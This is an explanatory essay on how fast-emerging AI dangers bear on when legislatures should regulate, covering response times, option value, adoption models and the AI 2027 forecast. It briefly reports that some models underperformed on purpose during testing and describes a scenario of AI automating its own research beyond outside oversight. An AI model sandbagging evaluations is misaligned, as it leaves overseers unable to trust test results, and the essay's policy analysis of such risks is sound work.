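# Sudden AI Dangers and the Timing of Regulation

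## What a sudden AI danger is and why the date of a rule matters

A rapid-onset risk is a danger that goes from absent or unproven to serious in less time than a normal law takes to pass and take effect. Some AI researchers and developers warn that AI could produce one within months. Legislatures are poorly suited to deal with such a risk because they mostly act after a harm has occurred or after experts agree that it will. Suppose a legislature learns in March that a new kind of AI model could do serious harm by September, but its laws take two years to pass and take effect. The law would come eighteen months after the harm, even if every legislator were diligent and well advised. Much of the recent debate about AI law is about whether the mere possibility of such a risk should change which rules lawmakers take up first and when those rules take effect.

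The argument is mostly about frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, summarizing a contract and answering a chemistry question. As better models are released, a frontier model becomes an ordinary one after a year or two.

Recursive self-improvement happens when AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then speeds up that research further. Forecasts of very fast progress, such as the AI 2027 scenario, depend heavily on it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with the research, which is a problem for lawmakers. Fast progress could push officials into hasty restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable, but it could also prompt them to make reforms.

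### What exactly is fast

"Sudden" can describe a jump in what a model can do, the spread of that ability to many users, or the harm once someone or something acts. The amount of warning differs greatly among the three.

Hacking ability is a good example of a jump. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in 2023 could handle cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience. In 2025 they began completing tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience. Over roughly the same period, their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%.

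Two years is quick, but a legislature could have acted in that time. Other jumps come with less warning. In *A Moving Target*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a new method can change capability levels overnight, as happened when developers first got models to follow instructions and later when they let models think for longer before answering.

Any warning of a jump comes from testing, and the developer gets it first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from over 100 experts, gives several reasons not to count on that warning. Test scores often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use, and some models in experiments have underperformed when tested. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. A legislature could easily get no warning of a jump.

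Spread tends to be slower, and outsiders can measure it, usually by the lag between closed models, which run on the developer's own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. For another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the lag was five months. In AISI's 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months. AISI does not offer the newer figures as a prediction.

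Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. A buffer of four months is short, but everyone at least knows it has begun when the closed model is released. There is no such buffer when a company adds the ability to a product that people already use. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week.

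The next stage is the harm itself. Toner describes a common fear that terrorists or other bad actors will use advanced models to hack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons. An attack on a power grid could be over in hours. Harm can also be unintended. Bengio and colleagues note that when many applications run on the same model, a fault in it can spread to all of them, including those in hospitals and banks. At this stage people get almost no notice, and only what they learned earlier can help.

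Some harms develop more slowly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), officials can normally track job losses through wages and employment figures over several years, although very rapid automation could outpace retraining and the growth of new kinds of work.

One part of an AI danger may be sudden while another develops slowly. If a company's model becomes much more capable overnight, there is still some time to respond if the company does not release it. An attack that takes an hour may follow years of visible improvement in AI hacking ability. People who call an AI danger sudden should therefore specify which part they mean.

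### The warning interval and the response time

The warning interval is the time between the first convincing evidence of a danger and serious harm from it. The response time runs from that same evidence to a working rule. Waiting for evidence is safe only if the warning interval is longer than the response time:

*warning interval > drafting + passage + wait for the start date + staffing + enforcement*

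In the March example the left side is six months and passage alone is 24.

The best statistics cover a law's passage through the legislature. In the European Union, laws in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term took an average of 17 months to pass when negotiators agreed at first reading and 39 months when they needed a second (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). First-reading agreements accounted for 86% of files, according to *Adoption of OLP acts* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). Weighting the two averages by these shares gives about 20 months, excluding the drafting beforehand and any wait for the start date afterwards.

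*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that several federal AI measures took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment. The slowest took 664 days, but it dealt with a research fellowship at the National Weather Service, which Congress had little reason to hurry. Another, on AI training for federal purchasing staff, took 445 days. These times reflect the ordinary pace of Congress and are a poor guide to how fast it could act in an emergency. The paper contrasts them with the gap of less than 100 days between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A new version is not in itself a new danger, but at that rate six could appear before a bill as slow as the fellowship measure became law.

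The remaining stages get less attention. A later start date gives companies time to comply. The agency needs staff who can interpret a model's test results and question the people who ran the tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that some institutions struggle to build that expertise. The rule has little effect until the agency can detect a breach and act on it.

These stages can overlap, since an agency can hire while it waits for the start date. Some of the work can also happen before there is any evidence. If a legislature already has a draft, or a regulator already has engineers, the response no longer includes the time needed for that drafting or hiring. This is the most modest case for acting early, and it does not require belief in a particular forecast.

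Failing the test does not prove that disaster will follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar comparison, between the time separating consequential capability changes and the time an adequate response takes. It cautions that the developer may hold the model back until controls are ready, or existing restrictions may already cover the new behavior. Fraud, for example, is a crime even when a model wrote the email. How much a slow response matters depends on the size of each change and the existing safety margin.

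Passing the test once does not guarantee passing it later, because the warning interval can shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development agreed between two countries. If the country that is behind cheats, the leader is safe as long as catching up takes longer than the leader needs to notice and react, or longer than the pause has left to run. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so catching up gets quicker. In the model it takes 12 months at the start, 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. A leader that needs eight months to notice and react is safe at the start, barely safe after one year and too slow after two, unless the pause will end before the cheater can catch up. Legislatures face a similar problem if AI progress accelerates without their procedures getting faster.

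Nobody knows how long a warning interval will last until it is over. People also disagree about when it began, because evidence that convinces a safety researcher in March may not convince a committee chair until July. By then, four of the six months in the example have passed.

### An older problem, and what speed adds to it

Scholars of technology worried about the timing of control long before frontier models existed. David Collingridge gave the problem its best-known form, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about the effects and be able to change the technology. Early on they can change it, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences". Once the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge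 and the dilemma of control*).

Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in gasoline. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but too much else depended on the car to change it easily.

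Collingridge thought trying to predict better would not work, and recommended keeping several options open and preferring choices whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. Economists have a related idea called option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that without some ability to predict, nobody can tell how much to spend on it. Croy adds that a less flexible course can be just as reasonable when a problem is pressing. Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. That seems right for AI, where tests and past trends are poor guides but still better than none.

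The pacing problem is simpler. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it to ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Adam Thierer, on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018), considers the Collingridge dilemma more or less a restatement of it. The two are different, though, because a parliament in 1908 that could pass any bill in a week would have had no pacing problem but still would not have known what rules to write for cars.

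Both problems seem to apply to AI. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, most respondents expected AI to develop faster than governments could regulate it over the next decade. One dissenter called the lag "an old argument and not universally true".

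History supports the dissenter. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of four decades of environmental and safety regulation, finds that control usually does catch up. For example, governments made manufacturers clean up their cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. The Collingridge dilemma in its starkest form leaves out this long middle period, when people understood the harm and could still reduce it, though doing so cost money. But the review counts late control as a success only where there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime.

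If a danger goes from unproven to serious in six months, that middle period, when its effects are known and control is still possible, may be too short to use or may not exist. A legislature can then no longer expect to start late and finish in time, as it did with cars.

Societies have controlled some dangers before the evidence was in. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the good safety records of nuclear power and civil aviation to the precaution that engineers and regulators built into the equipment, training and daily routines. In the 1970s, biologists held off on early gene-splicing experiments while experts assessed the danger. Control was strong in these cases even though knowledge was weak, partly because a fairly small number of competent organizations carried out the activity.

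Frontier AI fits this pattern only in part. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, so those companies are easier to find and inspect. However, the same review lists artificial intelligence among the weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many different activities, so a rule can easily cover too much or too little. An early rule is more likely to work when lawmakers can define precisely the activity it covers.

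### Priority and schedule

"Act sooner" can mean giving a rule higher priority or moving up the dates in its schedule. A rule's priority is its place in the queue, such as whether a committee takes it up this session or the next. Its schedule sets when it passes, takes effect, must be reviewed and expires. Giving a bill higher priority shortens drafting and passage, but does not change a start date set two years after signature. Lawmakers can also pass a rule early and have it take effect late, so that only the last stages remain if a warning comes.

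Policies for different AI dangers need different timing because some dangers give less warning than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that security and safety policies respond to demonstrations of what models can do, while labor policies can wait for observable economic effects. If a government waited for economic data before acting on a hacking tool, it would act only after an attack.

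Review and expiry dates affect how much harm a mistaken rule can do. An article in The Fulcrum argues that laws with expiration dates would make Congress more willing to try new ideas and check whether they work, which would ease the worry about entrenching a bad early rule. But expiry can also delay the response to a sudden danger. If a rule lapses in February and the warning comes in March, the legislature has to find the votes all over again before a rule is back in force.

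## Two proposals built on the value of waiting

If lawmakers expect to know more about AI next year than they do today, they have a reason to put off decisions that would be hard to reverse. Two essays on AI law apply this idea, known as option value, to legislation but give different advice. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, argues against passing new AI laws. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should hold off on restrictions but start building the ability to regulate now, almost whatever that takes. Winter and Bullock both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization.

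### What the essays recommend

The first essay borrows from corporate finance the idea of a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A mining company that owns a copper deposit can leave the copper in the ground, watch the price and dig when it would be profitable. That freedom is worth money even if the company never digs. Rinehart thinks a regulator with unused authority is in a similar position. Passing a rule today takes away some of the freedom to write a better one later, so the rule has to bring enough immediate benefit to make up for the lost flexibility. In Rinehart's view, when technology advances faster than the law, the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise.

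In this view, AI remains governed during the wait. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents that bear on AI, as well as consumer protection law, product recalls and court cases on discrimination by algorithms. Rinehart answers the possible objection that the risks are too great to wait by arguing that these tools already apply, and that speculative risks belong with the federal government rather than with hurried state laws. For existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, Rinehart writes that "detection is more important than prevention". Rinehart does not specify what evidence should end the wait, or how long a government would then need to act.

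Winter and Bullock agree that early restrictions tend to age badly. One of their examples is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to get ahead of home taping. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. But they doubt that a government can hold its authority in reserve and expect to use it well later. Their published essay makes four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, has a real chance of arriving within ten years.
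2. There is profound uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, and how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so society cannot wait until the technology exists.

In a preview version of the essay, Winter and Bullock list a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, especially under sensible governance. The published version introduces it later as a rough heuristic, on the grounds that new technologies have usually helped society in the long run. Someone who rejects this assumption can accept the other four and still want restrictions now.

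From these assumptions they derive a list of things to do early:

- Make developers publish their safety plans, report more sensitive details to a government agency and eventually submit to outside audits.
- Protect employees who report a serious danger, even when the company has broken no law.
- Set up secure channels for sharing information between agencies and with allied governments.
- Let agencies update legal definitions, and write some rules so that they take effect only when a specified event occurs.
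- Test models in government, support independent testers, and give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a firm legal basis and more money.
- Write voluntary security standards that make it harder for foreign governments and others to steal models.
- Hire more technical experts than current work requires, and keep a reserve of private-sector experts for emergencies.
- Avoid broad preemption, in which Congress overrides state AI laws, until there is a federal approach to replace them.

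Most of this would cost companies little. According to Winter and Bullock, a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have amounted to about five companies each sending the government one email every few months. Taxpayers would pay most of the expense. Winter and Bullock argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money spent on a measure is wasted, the other 5% justifies the cost many times over.

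The essays disagree less than they seem to. Detecting a dangerous model requires people who can test it and a law or agreement that gives them access. Anyone who ranks detection above prevention, as Rinehart does for the worst risks, has some reason to support the testing and reporting on this list.

### Where the theory comes from

Economists first studied the value of waiting in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, separately studied choices that nobody can undo. Henry's example was a highway around Paris that would permanently destroy old public forest. If the government kept the forest, it could still build the road later.

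Suppose the road is worth 100 and the forest will turn out to be worth either 20 or 160, with equal odds, once people know more about it. The forest's average value is 90, so a planner who looks only at averages builds the road and gets 100. A planner who waits for the answer builds the road if the forest is worth 20 and keeps the forest if it is worth 160, which gives an average of 130. Waiting is therefore worth 30, minus any loss from the delay. Henry proved more generally that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not mind risk.

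Environmental economists call this gain quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business in a 1994 book, and Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) examined how the two relate. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* explains that the value arises in business because, with most investments, a firm can delay spending its money but cannot get it back afterwards.

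Applying the idea to law assumes that waiting brings information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's planner learns about the land as time passes, whether or not anyone develops it, which they called "independent learning". Legislatures will learn some things about AI this way, just by reading the news, but they will not learn the results of a company's private safety tests unless somebody makes the company report them. A reporting law is itself a way of learning, so the usual argument for waiting applies less strongly to it.

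According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognized, but it can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. For example, someone who badly needs income this year may sensibly build on the land before all the facts are known.

### Rules and harms can both be irreversible

In Henry's example, the forest stays as it is while the planner thinks, but AI keeps changing while a legislature thinks because companies go on training and releasing models. Some of what they do is permanent. For example, a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

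A rule and the harm it is meant to prevent may therefore both be irreversible. Option value favors delaying a rule that would be hard to repeal, but it also favors holding back an activity that could cause hard-to-repair harm, and holding it back may require a rule. The OECD makes the same point about public projects in general, where the benefits and the costs of a policy may both be irreversible.

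Rules do tend to stay in place. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and repealing a statute takes another statute. Repeal also doesn't recover the money spent on compliance or the benefits of products that were never built. Winter and Bullock describe nuclear power as a case where rules arguably did lasting damage, since hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear plants could have prevented. Harms such as deaths can be even more permanent than a bad law, which Congress can in principle repeal.

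Climate economists have studied the same tension for longer. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, but scientists keep learning how much damage it does. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes models in which waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better when learning is slow and the climate could tip quickly. A sudden AI danger resembles a fast tipping point, so the case for waiting depends on whether tests improve quickly enough to reveal the danger before it arrives.

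### Waiting to use the technology

Option value can also be a reason to slow the technology down. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth in every sector but may turn out to be dangerous. In their model, a disaster is coming with probability μ, and if so, it arrives at an average rate of λ per year. Sectors that use the technology then suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and each has a probability η of being unable to switch back.

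A planner who cares about everyone's welfare adopts the technology in a sector when

*gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it after a disaster*

The first two terms on the right give the expected yearly rate of disaster. The loss is the future value of what the old technology would have produced, plus the continuing damage, minus whatever the new technology still produces.

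Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that one is coming. The planner therefore adopts the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and adds others as μ falls. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average. μ falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster and to about 8% after twenty. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

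Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the surprising result that a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. It does more damage if it goes wrong, because damage grows with capability. And when future gains are growing quickly, a short delay loses only a small share of the total gains. But if the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth leads to faster adoption.

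Private firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The paper's remedies are a tax on use or a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors may use the technology freely and high-damage sectors must wait until a set date. The theory Rinehart uses against early rules can therefore also support an early rule.

It is less clear how far this applies to sudden AI dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman say that the values of the key quantities are hugely uncertain, so the figures of 40 and 60 years should not be taken as recommendations. Their model also requires growth to stay below the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% in the example, and recursive self-improvement could push growth well above that. Finally, the model assumes a single technology with a lengthening safety record, whereas frontier developers release new AI models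 every few months, and an older one's clean record may reveal little about what a newer one can do.

The model also simplifies by assuming that society learns at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) let people learn by doing as well as by waiting. Scaling up a technology reveals what it does, but nobody can scale it back down. Waiting is safer but delays the benefits. They prove that the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows, is to cap how much the technology may grow in each period and revise the cap as evidence comes in. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

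Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the cap should be. In hindsight, they consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. A slower pace can also allow time for safety research and new institutions, but only if people use the time for them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), safety knowledge comes from the same computing power that advances the frontier, so the value of a pause depends partly on how much of that power goes to safety work.

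### An invented example

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the legislature's choice. Costs are in billions of dollars.

A danger arrives with probability p = 0.1 and causes a loss of L = 2,000, so the expected loss is 200. A rule costs 20. If lawmakers pass it now, they know little, so it prevents only e = 30% of the loss. If they pass it after the danger becomes visible, they know more, so it prevents 60%, but only if it takes effect in time. The probability of that is s, the chance that the warning interval is longer than the response time.

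*expected cost of acting now = 20 + 200 × 0.7 = 160*

*expected cost of waiting = 2s + 200 × (1 − 0.6s)*

The term 2s is the average cost of the rule if the legislature waits. It pays the 20 only if the danger appears and the rule is in time, so the average is 0.1 × s × 20. Suppose also that the legislature can raise s by spending 5 on preparation, such as hiring staff or writing a draft.

| Choice | Chance of being in time (s) | Expected cost |
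|---|---|---|
| Act now | does not matter | 160 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 93.8 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 176.4 |
| Prepare, then wait | 0.2 raised to 0.6 | 134.2 |
| Prepare, then wait | 0.2 raised to 0.3 | 169.6 |

Waiting and acting now are equally good when s is about 0.34. Above that, waiting is better, even though in most of those cases the chance of being too late is substantial. Below that, a poor rule now is better than a good rule that will probably come too late.

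Preparation is worth its cost if it raises s by a little over four percentage points, but waiting is better than an early rule only if s reaches about 0.38. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.3 is therefore worth the money if the legislature is going to wait anyway, though acting now would still be better.

The example also shows that a 5% chance of success does not always justify the expense. Suppose preparation has a 5% chance of raising s from 0.2 to 0.6 and otherwise does nothing. Success would bring a gain of about 47, so the expected gain is about 2.4, less than the 5 spent on preparation. If the possible loss were ten times larger, the expected gain would be about 24 and the spending would be justified. Winter and Bullock would presumably reply that the stakes with transformative AI are far larger than 2,000. They may be right, but the argument then depends on estimates of the stakes and of how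 much a measure helps.

The probability of the danger matters too. If it is 5% instead of 10%, waiting costs less than acting now (88.2 versus 90), even when s is only 0.2. Two people can therefore agree that the legislature would probably be late and still disagree about passing a rule.

This model omits several things, and some would change the answer. For example, it has no way to repeal or improve a rule. Suppose lawmakers who acted early could switch to the better rule, at a further cost of 20, if the danger appeared and there was time. Acting now would then cost 160 − 58s, which is less than the cost of plain waiting when s is below about 0.67. Much of the case for waiting in this example depends on assuming that an early rule stays as it is.

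The model also assumes that the early rule helps. If the rule prevented only 10% of the loss, it would save no more than it cost. Some rules could even do harm. For example, a law that penalized developers for finding dangerous abilities might lead them to test less.

The proposals also leave out rivals abroad. A restriction at home prevents less harm if the same work moves to another country. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the overall risk of catastrophe, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. This objection is strong against a ban on development but much weaker against a reporting law, which gives a company little reason to move.

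### Precaution and the cost of delay

People who want restrictions before the evidence is complete often appeal to the precautionary principle. Its strictest form prohibits any activity that might endanger the public until whoever wants to do it proves it safe. Winter and Bullock reject this version because every major technology carries some risk and a rule can do more harm than the danger it addresses. They find the European Union's version more reasonable because it involves comparing the downsides of regulating with those of failing to regulate.

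Another version applies only to catastrophes. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that advanced AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. With infinite stakes on both sides, the argument gives no reason to choose one course of action over another.

Caution does not need a special principle, though. The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is risk-neutral and weighs only costs and benefits, but still adopts the technology slowly because some of the damage would be permanent.

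Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, offer a further reason for acting early. They study AI as a complex system, one with many interacting parts in which a small failure can spread. In such systems, they argue, the harm from delay often multiplies, while the harm from early action often just adds up. Delay could then do orders of magnitude more harm than acting too soon.

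Their main analogy, a pandemic, fits the claim well. If infections double every three days, a two-week delay lets them grow about 25-fold. Closing a border costs roughly the same per day whenever it happens, but it achieves much less once the disease is widespread.

Some AI failures could spread in a similar way. Kolt and colleagues mention a flaw in a widely used stock trading tool and a failure in a system connected to critical infrastructure. The damage from a single attack, by contrast, may be enormous without growing as officials wait. In the invented example above, each reduction of 0.1 in s adds the same 11.8 to the loss from waiting, so that loss is large but grows linearly instead of multiplying.

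Whether the other half of the claim holds depends on the rule. Kolt and colleagues give the example of requiring extra guardrails after early results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The cost of those guardrails is probably close to a fixed sum. But if a rule slowed economic growth for decades, its cost would multiply, because growth compounds. An economy growing at 3.8% a year, the higher figure in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, ends up about twice as large after 40 years as one growing at 2%.

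So the claim holds best for inexpensive safeguards on systems that connect to many others, and gives much less support to a long ban on development. Kolt and colleagues qualify it with "often", make the argument depend on how interconnected the systems are, and call for further work in specific settings. Their evidence comes from pandemics and failing networks, and nobody has yet made similar measurements of the harm from delaying an AI rule.

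### Objections to holding back

A regulator's option can expire without notice. Unlike a mining company, which usually knows when its lease runs out, a government does not know when a dangerous model will appear. By the time it does, a new law may take too long.

Rinehart answers that existing law covers a great deal and that agencies can use their current powers without waiting for a legislature. This is a good answer for fraud, discrimination and defective products, but a weaker one for new abilities that become dangerous before anyone misuses them. Winter and Bullock point to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They write that releasing a model that capable to the public without warning would probably have been legal and could have done significant harm.

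Waiting also has drawbacks for companies. Rinehart acknowledges that businesses can see a regulator's flexibility as uncertainty, and that they often ask for rules to reduce it. Uncertainty can hold back the investment that opponents of regulation want to protect. According to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, stable and credible policy may do more to encourage investment than tax incentives. Rinehart replies that a badly written law, passed in a hurry to provide certainty, could leave everyone worse off. That is possible, but it depends on the quality of the particular law and does not show that delay is usually better.

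The best argument for holding back is that lawmakers rarely repeal early rules, and it applies to transparency and reporting laws as well as to bans. A form that takes an hour in the first year can take a month in the tenth, and Winter and Bullock concede that reporting could become burdensome if lawmakers design it badly. They want agencies, which can act faster than Congress, to keep the definitions up to date. An expiry date would force a review too, though neither measure is guaranteed to work. The difficulty of repeal is also a reason to be careful about laws that forbid regulation, since a ten-year ban by Congress on state AI regulation would be as hard to reverse as any other statute.

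### Objections to building capacity

Libertarian critics worry that a government with the tools to regulate will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock cannot rule this out. They reply that most of their measures give officials information rather than power over companies, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. Bullock (2026) adds that companies may come to prefer a capable regulator, because if the public suddenly demands action, a government that does not understand the technology may write a sweeping rule rather than a narrow one.

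An agency could also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it oversees or the politicians who control it. Companies are a likely source of capture because they have most of the expertise. The UK has made hiring researchers from frontier labs a performance target for its AI Security Institute (AISI), which is sensible but brings in people with ties to the industry. Outside auditors and published safety plans would help because they let people who depend on neither side check the work.

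Political control may be harder to guard against. A reader responding to Bullock argued that "radical optionality is difficult" when agencies are politicized, and cited a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026 that, in the reader's account, ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of the danger of abuse, and they suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. That would limit some abuses, but it would not stop a new administration from dismissing an agency's experts. Capacity is easier to lose than the essay's emphasis on hard-to-remove rules might suggest. The Biden-era reporting rule, for example, never took effect because the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

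Even a capable and independent agency may never get to act. Preparation helps only if it makes a timely response more likely, and hiring engineers does not secure the votes needed in Congress. *Radical Optionality* lists conditional rules as one way to address this, since lawmakers would vote on them in advance, but it does not specify what evidence should trigger them. Without some agreement on that, the engineers could detect a danger and still spend months explaining it to a committee.

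Concentrating expertise could also slow the spread of defenses. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) criticizes frameworks that leave evaluation to a few licensed bodies, arguing that security improves when many people have defensive tools and that a small group of approved evaluators can become a bottleneck. This criticism partly applies to Winter and Bullock, who support a carefully limited version of such bodies. It does not apply to whistleblower protection or better government hiring, which leave everyone else free to build defenses.

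Supporters of strict regulation complain instead that preparation is too little. Bullock accepts that people who are confident in the benefits of restriction will want more, but argues that they should still prefer this approach to the status quo. In the invented example, they would be right to want more if preparation leaves s below about 0.38. Nobody has measured s for any real AI danger, but the time it takes to pass a law, hire a team and get access to a model is easier to estimate than when the danger will arrive.

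## AI 2027 and later forecasts of very fast progress

The best-known forecast of very fast AI progress is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. In the story, OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 and by December has an AI that beats the best humans at every cognitive task. Those nine months are less time than Congress took to pass a measure to train federal purchasing staff in AI.

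### From automated coding to superhuman AI

The pace of the AI 2027 story depends on its "AI R&D progress multiplier", which compares the speed of AI research with and without help from AI. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. At a multiplier of 10, a normal year of progress takes 5.2 weeks (52 ÷ 10).

The multiplier applies only to progress from better algorithms. That is about half of current AI progress, and the rest comes from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, a multiplier of ten makes overall progress (1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5 times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at the old rate would take about nine and a half weeks.

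The table shows how the multiplier grows in the AI 2027 scenario. The last three rows come from a supplement, the *Takeoff Forecast*.

| Date in the story | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Time for a normal year of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help human researchers with coding | 1.5 | 35 weeks |
| January 2027 | Nearly match the top human research engineers | 3 | 17 weeks |
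| March 2027 | Do all coding better than the best engineers | 4 | 13 weeks |
| August 2027 | Do all AI research better than the best humans | 25 | 15 days |
| November 2027 | Vastly outperform the best human AI researcher | 250 | 35 hours |
| December 2027 | Outperform the best humans at every cognitive task | 2,000 | 4 hours |

In AI 2027, automated coding alone doesn't speed up AI research very much. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but the multiplier only reaches 4. Experiments still take time, and extra code helps less and less. The AI also lacks "research taste", or good judgment about what to study and which experiments to run. OpenBrain uses its new coders to build training exercises for that skill. Once the AI has it, humans no longer hold up any part of the research, and the multiplier rises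 to 25.

The supplement estimates that human researchers working alone would need 19 years to get from the August milestone to the November one, and another 95 years to reach the December one. If the multiplier grows by a constant percentage with each year's worth of work, the 19 years of work take about three and a half months and the 95 years take about two months, close to the dates in the story.

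Those estimates are extremely uncertain. The supplement's 80% range for the 19-year figure is 2.3 to 380 years. By the same calculation, that step could take anywhere from two weeks to six years. The scenario also allows for diminishing returns. At a multiplier of 100, AI might use up five to ten years' worth of possible improvements within weeks and then plateau.

The AI Futures Project presented 2027 as the most likely single year, never as a firm date. Its forecasters' medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. *AI 2027* says the events of 2027 could happen about five times slower or faster.

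The public also gets little warning in the story. OpenBrain doesn't release its January 2027 model, and outside the company only a few dozen US officials and some Chinese spies know everything it can do. Those officials have about seven months before AI takes over the research. The president considers nationalizing the company but puts off major action.

### The forecasts move later, then earlier

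Over the rest of 2025, the forecasters moved their predicted dates later. Eli Lifland, one of the group, lengthened the estimates a little in May, according to a note in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*. By July, further changes had added a year and a half to the median for automated coding. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) presented a new model that put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one had. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

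In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened. Measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction. AI's boost to research, which matters most to the scenario, was only 17% of the level predicted for that point.

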